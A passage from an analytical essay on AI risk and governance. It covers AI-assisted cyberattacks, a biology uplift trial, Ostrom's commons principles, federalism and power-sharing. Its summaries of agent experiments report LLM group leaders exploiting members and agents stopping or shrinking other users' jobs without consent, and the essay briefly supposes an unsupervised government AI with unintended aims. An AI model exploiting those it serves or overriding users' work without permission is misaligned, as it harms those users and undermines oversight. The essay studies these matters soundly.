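|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons spreading from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with planning attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

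All of these judgements assume that armed groups get access to capable AI.

Kempkey and colleagues report that drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The 2023 rate was about a hundred times the 2020 rate. There are later reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones in combat, but Kempkey and colleagues point out that the growth in attacks came first. They also stress that human skill, not AI, has spread from war zones so far.

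The Mexican figures are evidence of how fast armed groups can adopt a cheap technology while a government tries to stop them. A count of attacks doesn't measure the harm each one did, and these figures aren't evidence that AI has made the groups more dangerous.

Weak states seem to give such groups a better chance. In the Global Terrorism Index, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98% of deaths from terrorism happen in countries in conflict. Terrorism also weakens states, so these figures alone don't show which causes which. But one study they cite used a statistical method designed to separate cause from effect, and still found that terrorist groups survive longer in weak states.

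The hypothesis about great-power war has to explain why dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the rate of great-power war by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that this escalates, and the chance that nobody defuses it. The last factor can matter a great deal, because if diplomats defused 98% of dangerous escalations instead of 99%, twice as many would lead to war. AI might make escalations harder to defuse by flooding a crisis with convincing fakes, or by leaving leaders minutes to decide instead of hours. It might also improve early warning, and Kempkey and colleagues accept that the overall increase in risk may be small.

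The third hypothesis is the most speculative. A government that has lost many of its officials in a long war might let AI systems handle intelligence and coordination with little supervision. If one of those systems had unintended aims, it would have more power than in a well-staffed ministry, and fewer people could notice.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks are a better test of these worries because AI itself has spread to attackers. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new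 in kind. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The number of attempts has clearly risen, but the evidence that they have become more severe is weaker. Resold access also matters for policy because it lets criminals use a model even when its weights are kept secret.

Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, October would have had about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the monthly number in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also lead many companies to file reports, so attacks may have increased less than reports did.

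Defenders have the same tools, and they have been finding far more software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400.

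Fixing security flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though some reports were presumably too recent for anyone to have dealt with them.

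The backlog of unfixed flaws will grow as long as flaws are found faster than they are fixed, even if the rate of discovery levels off. Civil wars accumulated the same way in Fearon and Laitin's data. On average, about 2.31 wars began each year and only 1.85 ended, so 25 were in progress by 1999, although new wars had not become more frequent.

Developers with more resources can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings can't work at that pace. Once a fix is released, attackers can also study it to find the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't yet installed it.

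### The biology trial

The best experiment on biology gave a more reassuring result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either help from AI models or only the internet. They attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so AI made no significant difference.

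The trial tested models available in mid-2025, which are far behind those on sale in late 2026. It was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect. By a rough calculation, its results are compatible with anything from AI lowering the completion rate by nine percentage points to AI raising it by six, which would almost double it. The group with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

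Other studies have reached conflicting results. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that AI gave no statistically significant help in planning a biological attack. A RAND study from December 2025 found that newer models could guide users through technical steps of developing a biological weapon. The two studies measured different things, so the difference between their results isn't a reliable measure of how much the models improved.

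The need for practical skill could explain why cyberattacks have risen while the novices in the trial gained so little. An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but a novice still has to do laboratory work by hand, and written advice is a poor substitute for practice. This fits the evidence from war zones, where people have had to bring the skills with them. The explanation is less reassuring about attackers who already have laboratory training, whom the trial didn't include, or about a future in which robots do more of the work.

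### Why one release can be safe in one country and dangerous in another

Suppose a developer gives defenders a powerful model five months before attackers get one like it. A country whose banks, hospitals and power companies need three months to repair their systems will be ready in time. A country that needs a year will be exposed for seven months. If a stronger model arrives every five months, the second country may never catch up.

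Differences in prevention and recovery also multiply. Suppose two countries each face 100 serious attacks a year. The first stops 98 and takes a day to restore service after each of the other two, so it loses two days of service. The second stops 80 and takes ten days to recover from each of the other 20, so it loses 200. The second country lets through ten times as many attacks and takes ten times as long to recover from each, so it suffers a hundred times as much disruption. The same reasoning applies to a disease outbreak, where a country needs laboratories to detect it, hospitals to treat people and officials whose advice the public trusts.

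Weak states have some protection because they often have less to attack. A clinic that keeps paper records can't lose them to a hacker, and criminals who want a ransom prefer victims who can pay. The evidence from autumn 2026 doesn't show that weak states suffered more. Most of it comes from Britain and Japan, which have capable governments, but that is partly because they have agencies that count attacks, and many countries don't.

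Public records may understate AI failures in countries with strong administrations. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) found that between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These countries may have had fewer failures, but Niu suggests that their officials may instead have resolved failures internally, without the public finding out. If so, a government could look more resilient than it is until a failure occurs that officials can't keep quiet.

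A developer that releases a model's weights can't limit the release to countries that are ready for it. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and they may judge the risk by what their own country could withstand. If the harm could cross borders, this would be a mistake even for a developer that cared only about its own country, because weak defences elsewhere would put that country at risk too. A virus that escapes from a country without disease surveillance can reach one that has it, and criminals can attack foreign banks from a place where the police can't find them.

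Capable states could also respond in dangerous ways. Hanson and Sigman deliberately measure what a state can do, not whether anyone can restrain it, so a despotic state can score highly. Hammond points out that 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, and that the United States still has security measures it adopted in response, which he considers an overreaction. After a few serious attacks with AI, voters might trade liberty for safety, as Altman fears. A country might then survive the spread of AI but leave the corridor by becoming despotic.

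Rich countries can share some defences easily. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, so one that Microsoft pays for can protect a ministry in a poor country as soon as someone there installs it. Rich countries can't share a working health system or an honest police force this way. A poor government could rent AI defences from a foreign company, but the company could switch them off.

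## What self-governed commons show about shared control

Farmers who share a canal depend on those upstream, who can take the water before it reaches the rest. A country that rents its AI defences also depends on others who can cut it off. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless someone owns it or a government controls it. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all the milk but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass.

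Elinor Ostrom pointed out that Hardin had described a pasture open to anyone. Many real pastures, forests and fisheries belong to a known group that makes its own rules. Some of these groups have failed, but others have lasted for centuries. The lasting groups shared control of something valuable without a ruler, as rival governments would have to do with AI.

### Eight principles and a water court

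In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom found that the lasting groups shared eight broad features, which she called design principles, but no specific rule. One of her cases was the farmland around Valencia in eastern Spain, where farmers have managed their shared water for close to a thousand years, according to Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*.

1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends. In Valencia, the right to water belongs to particular plots of land along a particular canal.
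2. Local fit. The rules suit local conditions, and people benefit in proportion to what they contribute. Valencia's farmers normally take water in turn, but in a severe drought the crops in greatest need come first.
3. A say in the rules. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. In 1435, 84 farmers from two canals met in a monastery to agree on theirs.
4. Monitoring. Someone watches the resource and its users, and either answers to the users or is one of them. Valencia's canals have guards, and a farmer waiting for his turn also watches the farmer before him.
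5. Graduated penalties. A minor or first offence brings a small fine, and serious or repeated offences bring larger ones.
6. Cheap dispute settlement. A water court has met outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday morning for at least five centuries. The judges are officials whom the farmers elect, and they usually decide on the spot, without lawyers.
7. Recognition from above. Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules. The Christian king who conquered Valencia in 1238 let the existing canal customs stand.
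8. Nested layers. Small groups belong to larger ones that handle larger problems. Each canal's association divides its own water, and the court sits above all the associations.

Together, the principles make it reasonable for users to trust one another. A farmer will usually wait for his turn if he expects the others to wait for theirs. The guards let him see that the others are waiting, and the court lets him complain without starting a feud.

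### How the principles fared in later tests

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies, which contained 77 detailed cases. Where possible, they recorded whether each community had succeeded and which principles it followed. They split three of the eight principles in two, making eleven. The table shows how many successful and failed communities followed each one.

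| Principle | Successes that followed it | Failures that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say in the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
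| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Recognition from above | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successful communities, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for all except nested layers, which most of the failed communities also had. That exception matters for AI because people who want many overlapping institutions to govern it rely heavily on nested layers.

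Successful and failed commons differed much more clearly in whether monitors were accountable to users. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that both had guards. In one, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no such role, and people were starting to take too much wood by the end of the study.

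As with divided armies, it's hard to tell cause from effect. A study of 95 community-run forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without. The researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already deteriorating. A thriving community might also adopt good rules because it has the resources to do so. Many of the original studies didn't mention every principle, which is why the totals in the table vary so much.

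Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, re-examined 69 of the same cases to see which combinations of principles went with success. They used a stricter definition of success, which required a community to avoid serious conflict and distrust as well as damage to its resource. The successful communities followed an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, while the unsuccessful ones averaged 4.3. Among communities that followed fewer than six, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Among those that followed more than nine, 86% of the irrigation systems, 83% of the forests and all of the fisheries succeeded.

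No single principle was enough for success. The two parts of local fit were the most consistently important, followed by graduated penalties. The importance of the others depended on what people were sharing. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place, such as forests.

The evidence is good that communities following more of the principles do better, but the findings about exact combinations are less reliable and don't justify prescribing a particular set. Only 27 cases had complete information, while eleven principles that can each be present or absent allow 2,048 combinations. The results also changed when Baggio and colleagues made different assumptions about the missing information.

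### Many centres with shared rules

A single canal association is small enough for its members to know one another. Ostrom and her husband, Vincent, thought larger societies could also govern themselves, through many centres of authority at different levels. *The Ostroms on self-governance* (Lewis and Aligica, 2024) traces part of this idea to cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. The Ostroms borrowed the principle, from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the problems it faces. A heater can't keep a room comfortable all year, because it can't cool the room on a hot day. Similarly, a ministry with one national fishing rule can't respond to differences between bays.

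If each community can write its own rules, people try many arrangements and learn from the results. This requires several levels of rules. The lowest level sets whose turn it is to take water. A higher level determines who may change the order of turns, and a still higher one determines how people choose those decision-makers. When a rule works badly, people can use the level above to correct it. China's warlords and Mogadishu's factions lacked those higher levels, so their authority was fragmented rather than polycentric.

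Formal rules for sharing control aren't enough by themselves. In 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from a local river without the treatment that stops lead from leaching out of old pipes. City, state and federal bodies all had some responsibility for the water. But a state-appointed manager had taken over the elected city council's powers, state regulators said the treatment wasn't yet necessary, and federal officials who learned of the problem were slow to overrule the state. The authorities changed course only after outside scientists tested the water and a local doctor found more lead in children's blood.

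New York City operates under the same federal system as Flint, but its water supply became an international model. Under a 1997 agreement with the towns around its distant reservoirs, the city pays for measures that keep the water clean, such as better handling of farm waste, and so avoids building an enormous filtration plant. The towns could bargain because they had something the city needed, while Flint's residents had lost their main way of influencing the people in charge.

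Polycentric systems can also decay without an outside shock. A rich participant can send lawyers to every forum and take each dispute to the friendliest one. Its victories make it richer, which increases its advantage in the next dispute. As the number of institutions grows, voters lose track of whom to blame, and officials learn to leave difficult problems to someone else. Many small compromises can also replace the one large change that the situation requires. How often these things happen is uncertain. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin et al., 2023) identifies change over time as a gap in the research and proposes studying how a system's results feed back into its later decisions.

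Formal equality can hide unequal power. Some critics of Ostrom's principles accept that having a say in the rules is good, but warn that powerful locals or officials often control decisions that look shared. Cox and colleagues mention a Tanzanian village where residents belonged to the assembly meant to manage the grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective. AI governance could easily have the same problem. A large developer can afford to send experts to every standards committee and public consultation, while a patients' group may struggle to send one person to a single meeting.

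### The eight principles and frontier AI

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that Ostrom's principles can guide the sharing of data, computing power and models. According to the paper, the principles apply even though copying a model doesn't use it up, because people still have to host it, document it and defend its licence, and they may leave this work to others. This reasoning suits projects like BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on publicly funded supercomputers. Its members worry mainly that nobody will maintain the shared resource. The reasoning is less helpful for a dangerous model, where the concern is that people will keep copies and misuse them indefinitely.

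Ostrom didn't design her principles for frontier AI, so applying them to it is an inference. The most promising case is a data centre that several governments own jointly and that holds the only copy of a powerful model.

The governments can list which members may use the data centre and how much computing power each may have. They can't do this for weights that someone has copied and published. Some of Ostrom's critics think clear boundaries are too rigid, because herders in the Sahel negotiate access to overlapping grazing areas as conditions change. But those critics don't want pastures open to everyone, and herders can see a newcomer's animals, while nobody can see how many people have a copied file. Weights move easily, more like tuna than trees, so by analogy with Baggio's findings, deciding who can obtain them is especially important.

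Self-governed commons can fit their rules to local conditions. New Mexico's traditional irrigation communities divide water by landholding in ordinary years, and members with more land do more of the maintenance. In a drought they change the rule so that everyone gets enough to survive. Governments could similarly share a data centre's computing power according to what each had paid, but reserve some for any member under a serious cyberattack. Matching benefits to risks is harder, because a country with no share in the data centre might still suffer from a virus that someone designed there.

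Eighty-four farmers can meet in a monastery to agree on rules, but a frontier model could affect everyone on Earth. People would need representatives to have a say in the rules for it, and a government might represent its citizens badly or not at all.

Monitoring takes the least effort when people do it as part of their ordinary work. Cox and colleagues describe a Peruvian village that irrigates one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water. Governments that shared a data centre could monitor each other in a similar way, because each would have a reason to check which jobs were delaying its own. Rival governments with separate data centres would need inspections instead, and the evidence from Nepal suggests that the inspectors should answer to the governments at risk as well as the one they are inspecting.

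The principle of graduated penalties assumes that everyone can survive the first offence. A farmer who steals water deprives his neighbours of an afternoon's irrigation, and he learns from a small fine not to do it again. If five governments each had to leak a dangerous model before learning not to, five dangerous models would be permanently available. Lewis and Aligica show that much of the Ostroms' thinking depends on people learning from mistakes, so this difficulty affects more than one of the eight principles.

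The governments could apply graduated penalties to smaller breaches that come before a disaster. They might respond to a late safety report with an extra inspection, take away some of the offender's computing power after a second late report, and suspend its access if it blocked an inspection. These penalties would help with carelessness, but they would do much less against a government that planned a single decisive breach, since it could follow every rule until the day it acted.

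A court that meets once a week settles disputes quickly by legal standards, but that is slow if an AI system is already attacking a power grid. The governments would have to agree in advance on what happens during a dispute, such as pausing the contested job while a panel considers it. Agreements made in time can last. Communities in New Mexico still share water under settlements that local courts approved more than a hundred years ago.

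Recognition from a higher authority matters most to companies. Two developers that agreed to delay dangerous models might need their government to confirm that it wouldn't prosecute them for restricting competition. Governments have no higher authority whose recognition they need, but that also leaves them without one to enforce their agreement.

Control over a powerful model could be arranged in nested layers. A hospital could set rules for how its doctors use the model, a national regulator could check the hospital, and an international body could control who has the weights. This would put decisions closer to the people with the relevant knowledge. But if the international body failed to secure the weights, that could undo the work of the lower layers, because a hospital's rules don't bind someone who has stolen the model.

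### Governing use and governing production

Cosmos Institute thinks Ostrom's approach suits the use of AI much better than its production. Oncologists learn where a cancer model fails by using it with patients, and a central regulator can't know this beforehand. A medical body could refuse to certify clinics that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer could charge careless clinics more, and a hospital could decline to buy the tools. Most of these institutions already exist. Together, they could force AI developers to meet standards the developers didn't write.

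Cosmos Institute accepts, however, that no number of professional bodies will change how concentrated AI production is among developers. It also thinks governments, sometimes jointly, have to handle the security of model weights and set limits on dangerous capabilities.

This division seems sensible but has two weaknesses. A profession may use safety as an excuse to protect its income. One reader of the essay pointed out that taxi drivers have an obvious reason to call self-driving cars unsafe, whereas Ostrom's fishers wanted both to catch fish and to preserve the stock. More seriously, customers can put pressure on a developer only if it needs to sell to them. A laboratory that kept its best model internal and used it for its own research or to gain political power would not need approval from a hospital or an insurer.

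Some people are more optimistic about communities producing AI together. The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* (2025) uses Ostrom's principles to examine Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models on scattered machines; EleutherAI, a volunteer group that reproduced advanced language models in public; and Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. These projects show that communities can build and maintain useful AI, but not that they could keep a dangerous model contained, since openness is central to how they work. Prime Intellect also gives people votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, so a say in the rules depends on wealth.

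### What AI agents do with leaders who can exploit them

Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks for people with little supervision. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, study agents that can save money by joining a group, but only if they let its leader make their decisions.

A group of m members shares a fixed cost κ in each round, so each member pays κ/m. An ordinary member also loses ℓ by giving up control. Joining is therefore worthwhile, with an honest leader, when

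κ − κ/m ≥ ℓ.

In the experiment κ was 1 and ℓ was 0.6, so a group needed at least three members.

The leader can exploit a member by taking an amount d from it each round. Members can leave only once every L rounds, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. If an exploited member leaves, the leader's own share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), which is an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)). That is 0.17 per round in a group of three but only about 0.005 in a group of fourteen, so leaders of large groups have little to lose. If every exploited member leaves and nobody replaces it, the leader does better to be honest when

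δ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ d × (1 − δ^L).

With d at 0.4, δ at 0.99 and L at 5, a leader can expect to gain about 1.96 by exploiting one member. In a group of seven, losing that member reduces the leader's gains over the rest of the game by about 2.26, so the leader does better by staying honest. In a group of eight the reduction is only 1.70, so the leader does better by exploiting the member. Thirty agents who all wanted to belong to a group with an honest leader would therefore need at least five groups.

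Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Half began with a single leader in charge of everyone, and the rest with every agent independent. Exploited members always found out and had to leave at the end of the period, though they might be able to return later.

Rival centres of authority appeared in all ten simulations. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members. But the groups were unstable. They grew, sometimes to fourteen members, then lost exploited members and formed again. After the first period, leaders exploited their members 53% of the time in simulations that began with one leader, and 42% of the time in the others.

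The leaders also took 92% of the total gain from cooperation in the simulations that began with independent agents. They took 104% in those that began with one leader, which left the other members collectively worse off than if they had stayed alone.

The threat of members leaving didn't restrain leaders much, because leaders could replace them. Given the same 1,988 decisions, GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, began new exploitation in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for Luna. In cases where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly emphasised that new members would replace those who left, while Luna's emphasised the drawbacks of losing them. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users is in a similar position, since losing one user hardly affects it. Users would have more influence if they could leave together.

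These simulations are weaker evidence about polycentric governance than the word "polycentric" suggests. The researchers applied the word to any period with two or more groups of the right size, but the groups had no court, no joint monitoring and no way to change the rules, so by the Ostroms' standards they were closer to fragmented. The simulations show fairly clearly that competition between leaders may not protect their followers, but they don't test whether Ostrom's principles would protect them.

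### One agent each or one agent for everyone

When agents share something, exploitation is only one danger. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had a separate agent. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a fully booked clinic, a queue of software changes awaiting release, group orders or trips, and a budget that researchers shared for running AI jobs overnight. In a typical scenario from the last setting, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens of output but had a budget of 100 million.

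The table gives average results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one. For the other two settings, it shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible.

| Setting | Model | One agent each | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
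| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Software queue | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 71% | 84% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 65% | 74% |

For group orders and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

The separate agents failed in several ways. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the percentage of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. (One of the researchers works for Anthropic, which makes Opus.) In group orders, someone nearly always told the agent placing the order about the special request, but that agent often ordered before reading the message.

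More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could already see one another's notes on patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without private messages and 70% with them, in the runs that allowed a direct comparison.

Better rules helped a great deal. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending a call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. In the computing budget setting, adding a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first let teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. Rerunning failed group orders fixed 46% of the Opus 5 failures when nothing was changed and 73% when the agent had to read its messages before ordering.

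These improvements fit Ostrom's view that the rules matter as much as the number of decision-makers. But the researchers wrote most of these rules and imposed them from outside, while Ostrom's farmers had to write and impose their own. The single agent also had unusual advantages. It saw everyone's requests and had no interests of its own, much like the ruler in Duffy and Kim's experiment who earned exactly what a producer earned. *Worse Together* therefore measures what a group loses through poor coordination, but not what it might lose to a controller that abuses its power.

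Neither experiment is strong evidence about human institutions. Valencia's farmers lived beside one another for generations and needed the water to grow food, while the agents met for one simulation and could lose only points. Many of the agents in a group were also copies of the same model. Changing the model or a few lines of instructions sometimes affected the results more than changing who was in charge.

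Experiments with people are better evidence here. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite one in which members of Chilean fisheries often all joined a single group when monitoring was cheap, but split into many smaller groups when there was no monitoring. If governments behave similarly, cheap and reliable ways to inspect data centres would make a broad agreement on AI more likely. However, rival governments have much more reason to fear one another than fishers who share a coast do.

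## Federations and power-sharing: which divisions of authority last

Governments that feared one another, or a common enemy, have sometimes agreed to share power. In a federation, such as the United States or Switzerland, the central government and the members each have powers that the other can't lawfully take away. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that politicians accept this bargain mainly because they want to meet a military threat, or pose one, and are too weak to do so alone. For the bargain to last, both sides have to keep to it after the fear that led to it has faded.

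### How federations fail

Riker saw that a federation can fail in two ways. The centre may absorb its members until they are only administrative districts, or the members may withhold money and soldiers, ignore common decisions and eventually leave. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) point out in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* that reducing one danger tends to increase the other.

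Suppose ten states each contribute 10 to a common defence, and each contribution produces benefits of 20, which all ten share equally. If everyone pays, each state gets back 20 for its 10. But a state that doesn't pay keeps its 10 and loses only 2 in benefits, so it gains 8 by cheating. The centre therefore has to be able to impose a penalty of more than 8, and soldiers who can collect a penalty can also collect more than the states agreed to pay. If a state can leave freely, the centre can take up to 10 extra before the state would do better alone. If leaving would cost the state 15, perhaps because it would have to fight a war, the centre can take up to 25. Making it harder to leave holds the federation together but also gives the centre more room to abuse its power.

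A federation lasts only if the centre and the members both have reason to meet their obligations. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo, 2005) calls such a federation self-enforcing. Holding the centre to its obligations is difficult because one state can rarely resist it by itself, and the centre can keep the others from joining in by leaving them alone. Barry Weingast argued in a 1997 article that a constitution helps by settling in advance which acts count as violations, so that people who would otherwise disagree can resist together.

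Jenna Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2009) describes another kind of cheating, in which one member shifts burdens onto others, for example by polluting a river that flows into the next state. She thinks no single safeguard can stop every violation. Courts can handle small ones but have little force of their own, while a threat to rebel is too drastic for minor ones. Several imperfect safeguards can still work well together. If courts, voters and rival parties each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a violation, at least one of them will stop it 87.5% of the time. If one party controls all three, the chance falls to 50% or lower.

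### Three ways to share power

Many countries that aren't federations also divide authority among rival groups, often to end a civil war. Strøm, Gates and colleagues, in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, collected 19 indicators of such arrangements in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. They expected three types:

| Type | What it does | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Gives each group a part in central decisions | Reserved seats and offices, vetoes for minorities, a mixed officer corps |
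| Dispersive | Gives regions their own powers | Regional taxes, police, schools and elections |
| Constraining | Limits what anyone in power can do | Independent courts, religious freedom, a ban on soldiers serving in the legislature |

They tested this with factor analysis, which finds indicators that tend to occur together. The indicators did fall into these three groups, though grand coalitions and bans on ethnic parties had little connection with the rest.

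*Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) used a global dataset to test whether inclusive, dispersive and constraining institutions were each associated with civil wars starting or resuming. Only constraining institutions, such as independent courts and civil liberties, were associated with a lower risk of civil war. Gates and colleagues think this is because inclusive and dispersive arrangements mainly concern political leaders, while constraining ones protect ordinary people. People whom the government doesn't persecute have less reason to join a rebellion, so rebel leaders struggle to recruit.

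The finding is plausible but less settled than it sounds. The same team's description of its data reports that inclusive power-sharing also has a calming effect in countries that have recently had a war. Causation could also run partly the other way, since peaceful countries find it easier to maintain independent courts. Most of the indicators record formal rules, which can differ greatly from practice. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, notes that Cyprus is one of the dataset's best examples of inclusive power-sharing from 1975 to 2010. Its 1960 constitution reserves a large share of power for Turkish Cypriots, but the island has been divided since 1974 and they take no part in the recognised government.

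Sambanis also re-examined Graham, Miller and Strom's *Safeguarding Democracy*, which found that constraining institutions consistently helped democracies survive, while federalism tended to destabilise them after a conflict. When he replaced its list of civil wars with another, the estimated effects changed enormously. He also found substantial support for the claim that regional autonomy makes renewed war less likely. He thinks cross-country studies can't yet identify the effects of power-sharing, because researchers lack a good way to separate them from the effects of the conditions that led people to adopt it.

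Negotiators usually reach power-sharing agreements while people are fighting, so a simple comparison would make the agreements look as if they caused violence. In *Building Bridges to Peace*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) tried to correct for this in 440 agreements signed between 1989 and 2020 by adjusting for how much violence they would have expected in the circumstances. After an agreement, violence occurred 8% less often and was 18% less intense. For the 73 comprehensive agreements, which often covered human rights and court reform as well as power-sharing, the reductions were 10% and 30%.

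These effects are modest, and nearly 90% of the agreements didn't stop the violence completely. In Libya, the intensity of violence fell by more than half after the first agreement but soon rose again. Comprehensive agreements may also do better partly because the parties who sign them are more serious about peace. Still, Mueller and Rauh, using a different method, also found that equal rights and access to justice went with less violence in the long run, which gives Gates and colleagues some support.

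Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019) found in *Power Sharing* that formal power-sharing rules promote peace mostly by leading groups to share power in practice. Similarly, a seat on a council that controls an AI system would probably give its holder little control if the chair could run the system without calling a meeting.

### When sharing power creates new rivals

Regional autonomy can weaken or strengthen separatism. Brancati (2006), in *Decentralization*, studied 30 democracies from 1985 to 2000 and found that decentralization directly reduced ethnic conflict and secessionism by bringing government closer to people and giving them more chances to take part. But it also encouraged regional parties, which reinforced regional identities, passed laws that favoured some groups over others and mobilised their supporters for conflict. In a later study of 37 democracies from 1945 to 2002,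 Brancati found that decentralization strengthened regional parties even after allowing for how divided the regions already were. However, not every regional party wants independence, so a strong one doesn't necessarily mean the country will split.

Bringing former enemies into the central government can lead to a coup. De Bruin, who studied how rulers divide their armies to prevent coups, has also examined coups after civil wars. According to Hamilton College, where she teaches, she argues that power-sharing gives established elites a new motive for a coup, because they fear losing status, and gives former rebels resources that make their own coups more likely to succeed. Her two cases, Burundi in 2001 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999, show how this can happen but not how often it does.

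Arming the weaker side can either strengthen or undermine a power-sharing deal. The political scientist Jack Paine points out that an opposition with more force can defend its share of power, which helps to enforce the deal. But it can also overthrow the ruler more easily, so the ruler may refuse to share power at all. By analogy, giving a junior partner in an AI project its own copy of the weights would protect it from exclusion but also let it act alone.

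### The United States and Yugoslavia

The thirteen American states first tried a very weak central government. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers but couldn't tax anyone, and the states often sent less than it asked for. Any change to the Articles needed the approval of all thirteen states, so Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block a federal import duty in 1782, and New York blocked another in 1786. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled that year, Congress couldn't raise troops in time, and wealthy Bostonians helped pay for a state force to put down the rebellion.

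The US Constitution of 1787 let Congress collect taxes and raise an army without asking the states. Only nine of the thirteen states had to ratify it for it to take effect. If each state independently has a 90% chance of supporting a measure, all thirteen will agree only 25% of the time, but at least nine will agree more than 99% of the time.

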